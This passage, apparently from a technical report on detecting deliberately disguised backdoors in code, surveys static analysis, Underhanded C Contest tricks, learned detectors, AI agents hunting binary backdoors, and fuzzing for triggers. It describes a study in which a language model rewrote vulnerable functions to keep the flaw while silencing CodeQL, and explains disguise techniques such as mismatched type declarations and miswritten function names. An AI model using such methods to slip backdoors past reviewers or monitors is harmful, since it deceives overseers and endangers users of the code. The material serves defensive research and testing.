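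Antiproof looks for accidental flaws of known kinds, and Shakevsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a new pattern until someone supplies an example. It might well catch a backdoor that imitates a common vulnerability. A vote counter that adds to the wrong total would be harder to catch, because the final stage accepts only a few kinds of proof, such as running code, reading a file or getting past a login, and a wrong total is not one of them.

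### Rewriting code until the alert disappears

Developers often take an alert's disappearance after a change as a sign of success. Cao and colleagues tested whether this is justified for CodeQL. They started with published vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages for which people had already marked the source and the sink, and kept 172 flows that CodeQL reported correctly. Most would let an attacker read files outside a permitted folder or run commands.

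For each flow, they asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, for three separate rewrites. They gave it the alert and the functions along the flow, but no information about CodeQL's internals or the results of its earlier attempts. It could change one function, and the rewrite had to keep the vulnerability, look like routine maintenance and stop CodeQL from reporting the flow.

One researcher checked all 514 valid rewrites by hand, and another rechecked every success. They counted 70 successes, or 13.6% of the rewrites. With three tries at each flow, the model silenced 45 of the 172, or 26.2%, at a cost of about 51 cents each. In 63 of the 70 cases, CodeQL no longer reported any problem of the same type in the rewritten function. The researchers confirmed that untrusted data still reached the sink but did not build working attacks.

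They also asked the same model to refactor the same functions for readability, without mentioning a vulnerability or an alert. None of these 516 rewrites silenced CodeQL, even though they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with three for the successful rewrites. Ordinary tidying therefore seems unlikely to hide a flow by accident. However, the model's three refactorings of a function were usually much the same, so this baseline covers less variety than 516 independent rewrites would.

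To find the causes, Cao and colleagues restored one part of each successful rewrite at a time until the alert came back:

| Where CodeQL lost the data | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| A URL parser whose summary covers some parts of the result but not others | 43 |
| A function for joining pieces of text, which the summaries recognise only in certain forms | 17 |
| Other unrecognised ways of calling a function or preparing its arguments | 4 |
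| A function with no summary | 3 |
| CodeQL's core analysis of the program's own code | 3 |

Library summaries account for 67 of the 70 losses, and 64 of those involve functions that CodeQL already covers in part. The core analysis was much harder to evade. The model tried passing data through extra variables 45 times and unpacking it into new variables 74 times, and CodeQL followed the data every time. Cao and colleagues note that leaving the URL path out of a summary might be a deliberate choice to limit false alarms, so adding it could cause more of them. All 70 rewrites also worked against a newer version of CodeQL.

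Cao and colleagues ran the unchanged rewrites through ODGen, a separately developed tool that also tracks data flow. Of the 43 rewrites that silenced CodeQL and whose original flaws ODGen could detect, 32 (74%) silenced ODGen too. ODGen missed only 24% of the rewrites that CodeQL still caught, so the two tools' failures clearly overlap, though for different reasons. In 31 of the 32 cases, the rewrite used the URL parser. CodeQL has a gap in its summary of that parser, whereas ODGen usually lost track of the data when the program stored the parsed URL and read part of it later.

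The third tool, njsscan, looks for suspicious patterns near dangerous calls and does not track data. It missed 58% of the silencing rewrites and 48% of the others, but with so few programs, that difference does not mean much. All three tools could detect the original flaw in 30 of the silencing rewrites, and all three missed 16 of those rewrites (53%). Nearly all the evidence from the second and third tools concerns file access, so the overlap in what the tools miss could be different for other flaws.

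These results matter for code from untrusted authors because the model needed no special knowledge. Anyone who can run CodeQL can see whether it raises an alert and try again. The rates are weaker evidence of how well the rewrites were disguised, because Cao and colleagues judged for themselves whether a rewrite looked natural, knowing whether it had worked. They did not ask the packages' maintainers to review any.

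### Two files that disagree about a number

Linus Åkesson's winning entry from the 2015 Underhanded C Contest sends its data to all the right places, but two of its files interpret that data differently. The program is 66 lines long and compares two radiation scans by a standard method. According to Åkesson's mock documentation, it smooths each scan and takes the differences between neighbouring readings, then smooths the result. It treats the processed scans as vectors *A* and *B* and calculates

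cos θ = (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖)

The cosine is 1 if the peaks are in the same places and have the same relative sizes. The program accepts a warhead if the cosine reaches a threshold and the total radiation is high enough.

The trick is in the meaning of a type name, `float_t`:

```c
/* match.h, which match.c includes */
typedef double float_t;
double spectral_contrast(float_t *a, float_t *b, int length);

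/* spectral_contrast.c, which does not include match.h */
#include <math.h>
double spectral_contrast(float_t *a, float_t *b, int length) { ... }
```

In `match.c`, `float_t` means `double`, an eight-byte number. The file `spectral_contrast.c` gets its definition of `float_t` from the standard header `math.h`, where it is usually `float`, a four-byte number. No file contains both definitions, and the compiler would report a conflict if one did. Elaine Ou, in an article that Wheeler quotes, incorrectly says that Åkesson's header overrides the standard definition.

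The function that calculates the cosine therefore reads each eight-byte number as two four-byte ones. It reaches its allotted count halfway through the scan and ignores the right half. As Åkesson explains, the readings are whole numbers below about a million, so one half of each eight-byte number is all zeros and does not affect the result. In the other half, three bits of the exponent end up in the wrong field. This divides the exponent by eight, which is roughly like taking the eighth root. A value of 10 becomes about 2.6 and 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

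The comparison now depends on where the peaks are in the left half of the scan and hardly at all on their size. A country could remove most of the fissile material from a warhead and add another radioactive substance with peaks in the right half to keep the total high. Åkesson's example forgery passes at any threshold up to 0.72, including the 0.6 that the documentation recommends. A country needs only one forged scan that passes, so it could still cheat even though many of the 1,000 forgeries that Åkesson generated at random failed.

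XcottCraver writes that the judges liked the entry because the attack needs no tampering with the computer and the comparison method is real. A reader who misses the confusion over types will see nothing suspicious in the rest of the code.

A dependence graph for `match.c` shows two scans passed to `spectral_contrast` and the result compared with the threshold. A graph for the other file shows the function taking two arrays and returning a cosine. A benign program would have the same two graphs, and the same combined graph if a tool joined them by matching the function's name and arguments. The only sign of trouble is that the arrays have one type where `match.c` passes them and another where the function receives them.

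A type checker that reads the whole program can compare the two. *DCL40-C. Do not create incompatible declarations of the same function or object*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covers this mismatch and lists 15 tools that support it to some degree. IAR's *CERT-DCL40-C* documents one such check as a link analysis check, which means it examines the files together. The checker also has to replace `float_t` with the type it stands for in each file, because the text of the two declarations is identical.

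A stricter rule for single files would also help. gcc has an optional warning, `-Wmissing-prototypes`, for functions that other files can call but that have no earlier declaration. It should flag `spectral_contrast`. The obvious fix is to include `match.h`, which would make the two definitions of `float_t` conflict. Honest programmers also forget to include headers, so the warning alone is weak evidence of an attack.

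The mismatch recurs among the contest's winners. Alex Olson's 2013 program also has a mismatch between two files. In Emmanuel Colbus's 2007 program, the mismatch is with the C library's `time`, so a checker would need the library's declaration for comparison. A rule that CMU SEI rates as low in severity therefore covers the winning tricks of three years.

### The right connections and the wrong formula

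Even whole-program analysis has little to work with if a program uses the right data in the wrong calculation. In Jonathan Drechsler's vote counter, the check for a lowercase k reads the same variable and controls the same statements as a check for a capital K would, and only the constant differs. Other contest entries do the same with operators and functions:

- Ryan Cumings's vote counter misuses C's remainder operator, `%`, but the table row it chooses still depends on the same values as it should.
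- Jon Szymaniak's 2013 entry checks whether two accounts belong to different users. As XcottCraver explains, it combines two numbers bit by bit where it should ask whether both are nonzero. If the numbers have no 1 bits in common, the result is zero and the program treats two different users as the same one.
- Josh Lospinoso's 2015 entry should call `isinf`, which tests whether a number is infinite, but the first letter is missing. The function `sinf` takes the same argument and returns its sine, which is hardly ever zero, so C counts it as true.

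Narrow rules can catch some of these. For example, a checker could flag a sine used as a yes-or-no value. But remainders, bitwise operators and lowercase letters are normal in benign code, and a dependence graph does not show which one a program needs. The tester has to supply that information from a specification, such as the contest's rule that K is a vote for Kerry.

The specification also has to state the right requirement. Stephen Dolan's 2015 entry adds up the squared differences between two scans and then subtracts the largest, so that one bad reading cannot spoil a match. The formula is mathematically reasonable, and the code follows it exactly. But a `double` keeps only about 16 significant digits. If the first difference is 100 million times as large as the others, its square is 10¹⁶ times as large as theirs, and adding their squares to the sum changes nothing. Subtracting the largest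 square then leaves zero, which the program treats as a perfect match. A tester who checked the code against the formula would pass it. The contest's instructions instead specify the result, requiring the program to reject scans that do not match the reference, and Dolan's program does not meet that requirement.

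## Detectors that learn from code

Compiler warnings, lists of sensitive functions and graph queries depend on someone deciding beforehand what to look for. A learned detector learns this from many examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. DiverseVul contains 523,956 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, of which 41,377 are vulnerable. Underhanded programs are far scarcer, so researchers have mostly trained detectors on accidental vulnerabilities and openly malicious packages. Their results give only indirect evidence of how well a learned detector would work on underhanded code.

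### From a code graph to a score

A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for every node in a graph and repeatedly updates each list using the node's neighbours. Farmer and colleagues built one called VulGNN, which labels a function as vulnerable or not:

1. The graph tool Joern turns the function into a code property graph.
2. VulGNN splits each node's text into eight tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up 16 learned numbers for each token. Every node therefore starts with 8 × 16 = 128 numbers.
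3. Each node receives its neighbours' numbers, weighted by how relevant the network judges them, and computes 128 new ones. This happens six times.
4. The network averages the lists of all *N* nodes into one: *h̄* = (1/*N*) Σ *h<sub>i</sub>*.
5. A final layer turns the average into two scores, one for "vulnerable" and one for "not vulnerable", and the higher score wins.

In the 2003 kernel backdoor, the `=` node would receive information from `current->uid` and `0` in the first round, and from nodes up to six edges away by the last. Averaging the nodes then makes the backdoor harder to detect, because one odd node in a function with hundreds of nodes changes the average only slightly unless the network has learned to give it very large numbers.

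During training, the network adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors on labelled functions. Harmless functions outnumber vulnerable ones by almost 12 to 1, so Farmer and colleagues weight the error on each function by *N*/(2*N<sub>k</sub>*), where *N* is the total number of functions and *N<sub>k</sub>* is the number in that function's class. A missed vulnerable function therefore counts about 12 times as much as a false alarm.

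| Functions tested | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flagged functions that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.6% | 6.6% | 36.8% |
| From projects absent from training | 20.7% | 4.1% | 16.2% |

VulGNN has 1.1 million parameters, while the language models in the comparison each have at least 60 million. CodeT5 Small, the language model that did best on unfamiliar projects, still detected only 17.5% of the vulnerable functions in them, with 3.2% false alarms.

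Farmer and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all functions labelled correctly. Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 92% of the time, while VulGNN was right 89.5% of the time on the random sample.

When trained only on small artificial programs, VulGNN was 62% accurate on real code. Adding about 42,000 real functions to the training data raised its accuracy to 90%. Part of the gain may come from learning how rare vulnerable functions are, since they make up 37% of the artificial set and 8% of the real one. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a detector trained on planted backdoors will work on backdoors from elsewhere.

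### Graphs that choose what a language model reads

A language model can read source code without a graph, but a large package may not fit in its input, or a few malicious lines may be hard to find among thousands of harmless ones. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes GMLLM, a system that checks Python packages by using a graph neural network to find the code the language model should read.

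In GMLLM, a language model first writes a list of rules describing sensitive behaviour, partly from a sample of the training packages. GMLLM then builds a graph with modules, classes and functions as nodes and calls and other dependencies as edges. Each node gets a list of ones and zeros recording which rules its code matches. A two-layer network learns to classify whole packages, so nobody has to mark the malicious lines.

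When the network flags a package, GMLLM works out which parts of the graph led to that verdict. It gives each node and edge a weight between 0 and 1, known together as a mask, and adjusts the weights to minimise

−log *p* + λ₁ × (size of the mask) + λ₂ × (entropy of the mask)

Here *p* is the network's probability that the masked package is malicious, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other terms. The first term keeps whatever makes the package look malicious. The second removes everything else, and the third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. GMLLM passes the code around the 20 highest-weighted edges to a language model, which makes the final decision.

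Gao and colleagues tested GMLLM on packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. With GPT-4o as its language model, GMLLM detected 95.3% of malicious packages and flagged 4.1% of benign ones. GPT-4o alone detected 89.3% and flagged 8.7%. The gap in detection was widest for large packages, where GMLLM detected 87.2% and GPT-4o alone detected 67.3%. The researchers split the packages randomly into training and test sets, so variants of one attack could be in both unless they removed near-copies first.

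*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) selects code by slicing, without a trained network. Its tool prepares JavaScript files from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, for a language model. It first undoes common forms of obfuscation and separates libraries bundled into the file. It then slices backwards from dangerous operations, such as sending data over the network, and shortens long names and strings. If the result is still too big, the language model receives only the three pieces with the most sensitive operations.

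Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested 166 malicious and 346 benign files, all of them large. Given the original files, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 34.3% of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms. With CASHEWS, it missed 15.7% and flagged 0.9% of the benign files. Much of the improvement came from the model being able to read files it previously couldn't. About 30% of the originals were too large for it to read, and the researchers counted every unread file as judged benign.

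Slicing itself did little to reduce file size. It applied to 140 of the 512 files and typically shortened them by 0.6%, whereas keeping only the three top-ranked pieces typically removed 43% of a file that CASHEWS had split. Keeping only three pieces also caused some misses, when the malicious code was in the fourth-ranked piece.

### Malicious packages and underhanded code

Both systems look for operations that attackers use openly. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) counted 53,576 calls to sensitive functions in the malicious code of 6,239 npm packages, or more than eight per package. In 2021, such packages tended to collect details of the computer and send them out with `https.request`. Later ones more often use a single shell command for downloading. A tool that watches only JavaScript's network functions will miss the download, but the call that runs the command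 is still visible in the code.

Benign packages make many of the same calls as malicious ones. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) identifies this overlap as a major cause of false alarms in PyPI detectors. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues describe a harmless package with over 5,000 weekly downloads that a language model flagged only because it contained encoded code.

Underhanded code need not call suspicious functions. Linus Åkesson's winning program from 2015 compares two radiation scans using ordinary arithmetic, so GMLLM's rules would probably match nothing important in it. CASHEWS would find no dangerous operation to slice from, so it would keep the unsliced code. A language model might still detect the mismatched types, but neither tool would direct it to them.

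When Gao and colleagues tested GMLLM without its rules, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.7%, slightly below the 90.4% that GPT-4o achieved by reading the packages directly. This suggests that GMLLM depends on its rules, so high detection rates on malicious packages are poor evidence that the same system would catch a vote counter that adds votes to the wrong total.

### Searching compiled programs with AI agents

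BinaryAudit tests whether AI agents can find planted backdoors without seeing source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team and a reverse-engineering specialist added backdoors to open-source network programs and compiled them. An agent gets the compiled program and tools such as Ghidra, which translates machine code into approximate C. In most of the backdoor tasks, the agent must give the address of the function containing the backdoor, so correctly guessing that one exists is not enough.

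The leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 33 tasks and 26 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest detection rate, 49%. GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting reached 46% and flagged none of the clean programs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 17%. Across all the models that Grabowski and colleagues had tested by February, the false-alarm rate was 28%. With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little.

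In late November 2026, the leaderboard still had no model released after about March. The best score had more than doubled in the year before that, from 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 49%, so the leaderboard probably understates what current models can do. But newer models did not always score higher, and GPT-5.4 at its highest setting scored only 18%.

One case shows what the agents relied on. A backdoor in a web server runs any command that arrives in a particular field of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 searched the server's libraries for functions that run commands, found `popen`, and traced it to a function named `li_check_debug_header`. The name had survived compilation, and the model cited it as a reason for suspicion.

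The other backdoor runs a command taken from an incoming packet. It was in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the call that starts a shell, but it assumed that dnsmasq normally runs scripts this way and never checked where the command came from. Taint tracking is designed to trace where data comes from, so an agent that ran it on every call that starts a shell might have avoided the mistake.

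Grabowski and colleagues say that a skilled person could find the backdoors in BinaryAudit fairly easily. Both examples call a function that runs commands, so they resemble malicious packages more than entries in underhanded-code contests. BinaryAudit's scores therefore don't estimate how well a detector would find underhanded code.

### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that accompanies the label in its data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Function length is one such feature in vulnerability datasets. In PrimeVul, a widely used set of C and C++ functions, only 0.27% of the shortest fifth of training functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating fix reversal*).

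The detectors were measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, scored 0.836 after further training on PrimeVul. Ranking functions by length alone scored 0.813, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.848.

Bian and colleagues compared each vulnerable function with its repaired version to separate the effect of length from that of content. Repairs usually add code, so ranking longer functions higher puts the vulnerable version first in only 13.6% of pairs. CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in 41.9% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Two systems that combine CodeBERT with a network that takes code property graphs as input scored about 37% on the pairs they could process, so adding program structure did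 not remove the problem.

For 133 pairs in which the repair had made the function longer, Bian and colleagues then padded the vulnerable version with unrelated comments. CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in 12% of pairs before padding and in 91% once padding had made it the longer one, although the comments did not change the program. When the two versions were equal in length, CodeBERT was right in 83% of pairs with real comments as padding but only 28% with hyphens. These results make it hard to tell how much CodeBERT recognises of the flaws themselves.

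Length is not the only simple feature that does well. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 counts and measurements taken from the syntax tree, such as the number of loops and `goto` statements. They compared F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, with the detection rate *R*:

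F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The classifier scored 20.3 out of 100 on PrimeVul, and the best language model scored 20.7. A classifier using just one of the measurements reached over 90% of the language models' performance.

A more direct test is to remove the flaw and see whether the detector's classification changes. Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) did this for five detectors in *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, and on average the detectors still classified the code as vulnerable about 84% of the time. When the researchers instead altered irrelevant features and left the flaw in place, the detection rates of graph-based detectors fell by up to 29%.

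General-purpose language models also struggle to tell the two versions apart, even without training on these datasets. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave models each version separately and counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the repaired one. These are some of their results on 1,000 pairs, with two imaginary detectors for comparison:

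| Detector | Correct | Flagged both | Cleared both | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

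GPT-5.2 ties for the best F1 score, but so does a detector that flags everything. The share of correct pairs can also mislead, because a detector that flags each function at random with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 15.8 percentage points on this measure and Qwen3 8B scores 9.5, while the flag-everything and random detectors both score zero.

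Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so no detector could judge every pair of vulnerable and repaired versions from the function alone. But the function's text does contain usable information. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of open models, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of matched length. However, the classifier seemed to respond to code that repairs add, so it may partly be recognising repairs rather than flaws.

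Detectors can also learn coding patterns specific to particular projects. *JavaVulBench* (2026) compared ways of dividing Java functions into training and test sets. UniXcoder, another language model for code, had an F1 of 0.446 with a random division and 0.298 when no project appeared in both sets. CodeBERT's F1 fell to zero because it labelled every function from the unfamiliar projects harmless. VulGNN's detection rate fell by more than half in a similar test.

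Collections of deliberate backdoors have the same weakness. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) found that the labels in a widely used set of honest and backdoored solutions can be inferred from who wrote the code and which problems were chosen.

### Matched samples and simple baselines

The best way to keep a detector from relying on the author's style or the kind of problem is to have the same author write an honest and a disguised solution to each problem. The original author of a contest entry is rarely available, so the closest substitute is to pair the entry with a copy in which only the trick has been repaired.

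Even when the same author writes both versions, the disguised one will tend to be longer than the honest one, because a rare-input backdoor usually adds a branch. The author can compensate by giving the honest version a legitimate special case of similar size. The TriggerZoo apps with harmless triggers serve much the same purpose.

Including both the vulnerable and repaired versions of functions in the training data also helps. Bian and colleagues trained CodeBERT on another dataset, BigVul, which contained the repaired versions of nearly all its vulnerable functions. The model ranked 60.2% of test pairs correctly. When they removed the repaired versions from the training set, the figure fell to 47.8%. CodeBERT's F1 was 0.572 both times, so a tester using only F1 would have missed the difference.

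Testers should keep each project, including both versions of each program, entirely in either the training data or the test data. It makes sense to group contest entries by trick too, since many of them share one. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took a similar precaution by removing duplicates from the same attack campaign.

Dividing samples by date tests whether a detector can find vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data was collected. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) argues that success on unfamiliar projects does not show this. The date is especially important for language models, whose training data may include the old contest winners and their authors' explanations. A correct answer on one of these entries could come from memory, so new or unpublished samples are a better test.

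Finally, testers should run a few trivial detectors on the same samples and report their scores beside every result. Weissberg and colleagues recommend code metrics for this, and length and word frequencies are just as easy to compute. CodeBERT's AUROC of 0.836 is less impressive given that length alone reaches 0.813. If one of these baselines scores well above chance on a set of disguised programs, testers should rebuild the set before using it to compare monitors.

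## Finding the input that sets off a backdoor

Some disguised programs will pass every structural check, so a tester also has to run them and try to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Recognising that the resulting output is wrong is a separate problem. The chance of finding such an input depends partly on the number of tests, but much more on how the tester picks the inputs.

### The odds with random tests

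Suppose a share *p* of test inputs triggers the backdoor. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At least one test therefore hits the trigger with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Rare input | *p* | Chance of a hit in a million tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year divisible by 400 | 1 in 400 | Practically certain | 1,197 |
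| `:)` somewhere in an eight-character username | About 1 in 1,300 | Practically certain | About 3,900 |
| One 32-bit value | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.02% | 12.9 billion |
| `let_me_in` as a nine-character password | 1 in 6.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 630 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |

The username and password rows assume that the tester picks every character at random from the 95 printable ones.

The same formula gives an upper bound on *p* when *n* tests find nothing. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After a million clean tests, the bound is about three in a million. For a backdoor that responds to one 32-bit value, *p* is about 13,000 times smaller than that.

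The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, the vsFTPd backdoor opens a shell for any username containing `:)`. A few thousand usernames made of random characters would probably trigger it, but a million copied from real accounts might not. The tester could then correctly conclude that ordinary users almost never trigger the backdoor, even though an attacker who knows about it can do so on the first attempt.

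The tester must also draw the inputs after the author hands over the program. An author who sees the tests beforehand can easily choose a trigger that none of them contains.

### Boundary values and coverage

Boundary values are inputs at the edges of what a program accepts, such as an empty list, zero or the largest permitted number. They are worth trying first because programmers often make honest mistakes there, and underhanded code tends to imitate those mistakes. In Alex Olson's winning program from 2013, an empty account name sorts before `!!INVALID!!`, so it would trigger the bug if the program accepted it. A radiation scan of all zeros is an equally natural test for the 2015 entries that rely on NaN, since 0/0 is one way to produce it.

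Sometimes a tester can try every sensible value, as with the 32 legal combinations of flags in the 2003 kernel attack. But an attacker who can choose any number or password as the trigger can easily avoid boundary values and any short list of values to test.

Coverage measurements show what the tests have missed. Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches that the tests have taken, counting the true and false sides of each condition separately. If a million tests never enter a branch, the coverage report lists it, and the tester can read its code or write an input that reaches it.

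Line coverage, which records only whether each line ran, is less useful. Every call that reaches the inserted `if` in the kernel runs that line, so only a tool that records the two sides of `&&` separately will show that the right side didn't run. Tests also miss code in programs without backdoors, so a tester who reads every piece of unrun code will find the same false alarms that a tool looking for narrow branches produces.

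### Fuzzing guided by coverage

A coverage-guided fuzzer uses these measurements while it generates inputs. It starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, and makes small random changes to them. Whenever a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and uses it as a starting point for further changes. University of Virginia's *testing*, a set of course slides, works through a function much like this one:

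```c
void foo(int a, int b) {
    if (a != 0) { b -= 2; a += b; }
    if (b < 5) {
        b += 4;
        if (a + b > 50) {
            /* Q */
        }
    }
}
```

The fuzzer begins with `a` = 23 and `b` = 8, which fails the check `b < 5`. After several changes that don't help, it tries `b` = 0, gets into the second `if`, and saves the input. Some later inputs keep `b` = 0 and change `a`, and one with `a` = 151 reaches Q, so the fuzzer doesn't have to find both numbers at once.

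This only works if the program offers intermediate steps. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) gives an example that offers none:

```c
if (x == 0xbabdcafe)
    bug();
```

When a program checks four input bytes in a single comparison, an input that gets three of them right takes the same branch as one that gets them all wrong. *FairFuzz* (2017) explains that the fuzzer AFL reports no new coverage for such a partial match, so it doesn't save the input.

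### Matching a constant one byte at a time

A compiler can create the missing steps by splitting the comparison. AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, part of the documentation for AFL's successor, describes an option that turns 64-, 32- and 16-bit comparisons into chains of 8-bit ones. With `x` as an unsigned 32-bit number, the example becomes:

```c
if ((x >> 24) == 0xba)
    if (((x >> 16) & 0xff) == 0xbd)
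        if (((x >> 8) & 0xff) == 0xca)
            if ((x & 0xff) == 0xfe)
                bug();
```

The program behaves as before, but each correct byte now leads to a new branch. The fuzzer saves the input that got the first byte right and works on the second. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the four bytes one at a time takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses. Guessing all four at once could take 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

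A real fuzzer needs more than 1,024 attempts because it does not know which part of the input matters. If the four bytes are somewhere in a 512-byte image and the fuzzer changes one random byte at a time, it needs about 512 times as many attempts, or roughly 524,000. That still takes only a few minutes with a fast program.

LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for another fuzzer, includes the log of a run on a function that checks its input one byte at a time and crashes if the input begins with `HI!`. The fuzzer found new code at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the last log entry before the crash is for input 1,832. Guessing the three bytes at random would take about 16.8 million (2²⁴) attempts on average. Some of the improvement may come from a second technique that libFuzzer uses by default, which is to watch the values that the program compares and use them to choose how to change the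 inputs.

The fuzzer can often work out the input it needs directly from those values. If the input contains `aaaa` and the program compares the number for `aaaa` with `0xbabdcafe`, the fuzzer can replace those four letters with the bytes of `0xbabdcafe` and pass the check almost immediately. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022) traces this method to a fuzzer called RedQueen, whose developers noticed that programs often compare such constants with unaltered pieces of the input. When a program changes the input before comparing it, taint tracking can find the relevant bytes more accurately, but it takes a lot of computation.

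libFuzzer can also count how many bits differ between the two sides of a comparison and treat a count it has not seen before as new coverage. An input that moves from 16 wrong bits to 15 is then worth saving, even though the program takes the same branch. According to LLVM, this can halve the fuzzer's speed and make its collection of saved inputs several times larger.

These methods greatly weaken a hard-coded password, because the program has to contain the password to recognise it. AFL++ can also split calls to the standard C functions for comparing text, so finding `let_me_in` takes thousands of guesses instead of 6.3 × 10¹⁷.

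Checksums are harder. A program may calculate a checksum from a file's contents and reject the file if the result differs from the checksum stored in it. Almost any random change to the file causes a mismatch, so the fuzzer rarely gets past the check. A tester can usually remove the check from a copy of the program, fuzz the copy, and then correct the checksum in any interesting input.

### Solving for the input

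Symbolic execution can calculate an input instead of guessing it. In the `foo` example, let *a* and *b* be the starting values. The first block changes them to *a* + *b* − 2 and *b* − 2, and the second adds 4 to the latter. To reach Q through both blocks, an input must satisfy three conditions:

- *a* ≠ 0
- *b* − 2 < 5
- *a* + 2*b* > 50

An SMT solver will find a solution, such as *a* = 51 and *b* = 0. It solves `x == 0xbabdcafe` just as quickly, because the condition contains the answer. If the conditions contradict each other, the solver can show that no input takes that path.

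The number of paths is the main obstacle to symbolic execution. A program with 30 independent `if` statements in a row has 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) paths, and loops can add many more. *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* describes symbolic execution as a great way to get past constants in programs that are not too complex. Solutions to programming problems are often short enough to meet that condition, unlike most web servers.

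For larger programs, developers combine the two approaches. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) describes concolic execution, which mixes concrete and symbolic values. A tool runs the program on a real input, records the condition at each branch, and solves for an input that would make one of those branches go the other way. Driller, for example, fuzzes normally and uses concolic execution only when the fuzzer stops making progress. Later tools run both at the same time.

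### How often fuzzers hit real triggers

The ROSA experiments give some idea of how well fuzzing works on full-sized programs. Kokkonis and colleagues fuzzed each backdoor in the ROSARUM benchmark ten times for eight hours with AFL++, using its methods for getting past comparisons with constants. They did ten extra runs on one router program, for a total of 180, and the fuzzer triggered the backdoor in 156 of them.

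The length of a trigger did not reliably predict how hard it was to find. ROSA found the nine-character `sudo` password in about eight minutes on average, but took 49 minutes to find Poppler's one-character trigger. The password makes up most of the input to `sudo`, whereas the Poppler character must be in a comment inside a PDF file. The programs also differ in speed and starting seeds, so the trigger's position may not explain the whole difference.

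The router program, made by Belkin, shows how much seeds can matter. Its trigger is a secret value in the address of a web request. With ordinary web requests as seeds, the fuzzer missed the backdoor in all ten runs. Kokkonis and colleagues then used very short requests containing little except an address, and the fuzzer found the backdoor in seven of ten runs. They chose these seeds because an address is a convenient place to hide a trigger, and a tester who didn't know about this backdoor could have guessed that too.

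Even short fuzzing runs can be effective when they start from good seeds. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) gave a tool called Lily ten minutes to examine each change to a program, using inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions as seeds. Lily detected backdoors in an average of 90% of trials on single changes and 83% of trials on whole releases. A new program from a stranger has no earlier version to supply such seeds.

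A clean fuzzing run does not justify the 3/*n* bound, however long it lasts. The bound assumes independent draws from a fixed source, but a fuzzer bases each input on earlier ones and favours unusual code. A tester who wants both a thorough search and a statistical bound can run the fuzzer first and then a separate set of random tests.

### Full coverage and a wrong formula

Coverage can reach 100% while a program still gives wrong answers. Here is a simpler way to count the days in February:

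```c
int february_days(int year)
{
    if (year % 4 == 0) return 29;
    return 28;
}
```

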